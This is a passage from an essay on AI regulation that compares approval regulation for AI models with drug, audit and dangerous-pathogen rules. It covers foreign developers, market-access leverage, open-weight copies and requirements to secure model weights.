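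Tests of ability are therefore a better basis for strict duties, but a regulator gets the results only after the model exists. Until then, it can still use training compute to decide which developers to watch. A law could also count all the computing a company uses for research, since experiments and later training still need a great deal of it, according to Kaplan. Auditing is a useful precedent for this, because a company that sells shares to the public must have its accounts audited however ordinary its individual products are.

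### Foreign firms that want to sell

Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval regulation needs both a way to detect violations and an organisation that the government can punish. Both are easier to achieve in an industry with a few large firms. Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and the lack of well-established measures of catastrophic risk the two greatest obstacles to approval regulation for AI.

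Foreign AI developers pose a problem that drug regulators already face. The FDA has no police powers in India or China, but it can keep a company's drugs out of the United States. In 2008 it blocked more than 30 drugs from two plants belonging to the Indian manufacturer Ranbaxy. Five years later the company's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to selling substandard drugs, and Ranbaxy agreed to pay $500 million.

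Border controls still leave gaps. In 2007 and 2008, a contaminated blood thinner made with an ingredient from China was linked to dozens of American deaths. The FDA had never inspected the Chinese plant that supplied the ingredient, partly because it had confused the plant with another with a similar name.

American audit regulators used access to investors in much the same way. For years China wouldn't let the PCAOB inspect the audit firms of Chinese companies that sold shares in New York. In 2020 Congress threatened to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB couldn't inspect its auditor for three years in a row, later shortened to two. China relented in 2022 and allowed inspections. The first ones covered eight audits by two firms, and inspectors found serious deficiencies in seven of the audits.

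The threat worked because Chinese companies wanted American investors. Governments have similar power over AI companies that sell their models as an online service. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country. The service returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy information and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. A developer's own government has even more power. Anthropic had to withdraw earlier Fable and Mythos models because of government directives, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026).

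Countries with strict rules may worry that developers will move elsewhere. The history of drug regulation is mildly reassuring. European rules used to be looser than American ones, but Carpenter and Ezell point out that Europe moved towards the American standard, and many observers came to consider its rules stricter.

But a country with lax drug rules mostly endangers its own patients, whereas a model from a country with lax AI rules could help someone attack a hospital anywhere. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think common minimum rules matter far more for AI than for drugs. They also see a drawback in making rules too uniform, because governments learn from one another's experiments.

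### Copies with no seller

Controlling access to a market doesn't restrain people who don't need that market. A foreign laboratory that publishes a model's weights for free has no sales to lose, and a thief who copies a model won't apply for approval. Drug agencies face a mild version of this problem with illegal online pharmacies, but those pills still have to be manufactured and shipped across the border, and officials can try to stop each shipment. A model can be copied for almost nothing and sent abroad without passing through customs.

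This kind of problem is almost new to the four institutions. A regulator can stop a doctor or an auditor from working by striking off or banning them. Punishing a developer that has published a dangerous model may discourage the next developer, but it leaves the copies in circulation.

Regulators would still have some power over the use of such models. They could forbid banks and hospitals to use an unapproved open-weight model, and those institutions would mostly obey because they have licences and customers to lose. They could also require companies that rent out computing to refuse service to people running the model. Neither rule would do much to stop a criminal from running it on a few good computers of their own.

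The closest precedent for protecting AI models from theft is the regulation of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, since a stolen virus can multiply just as a stolen model can be copied. American laboratories that keep the most dangerous germs must register with the government, allow inspections and have their staff screened. These duties begin when a laboratory acquires the germ, before anyone develops a product from it. A similar rule for AI would require a developer to secure a model's weights from the start of training, whether or not it planned to release the model.
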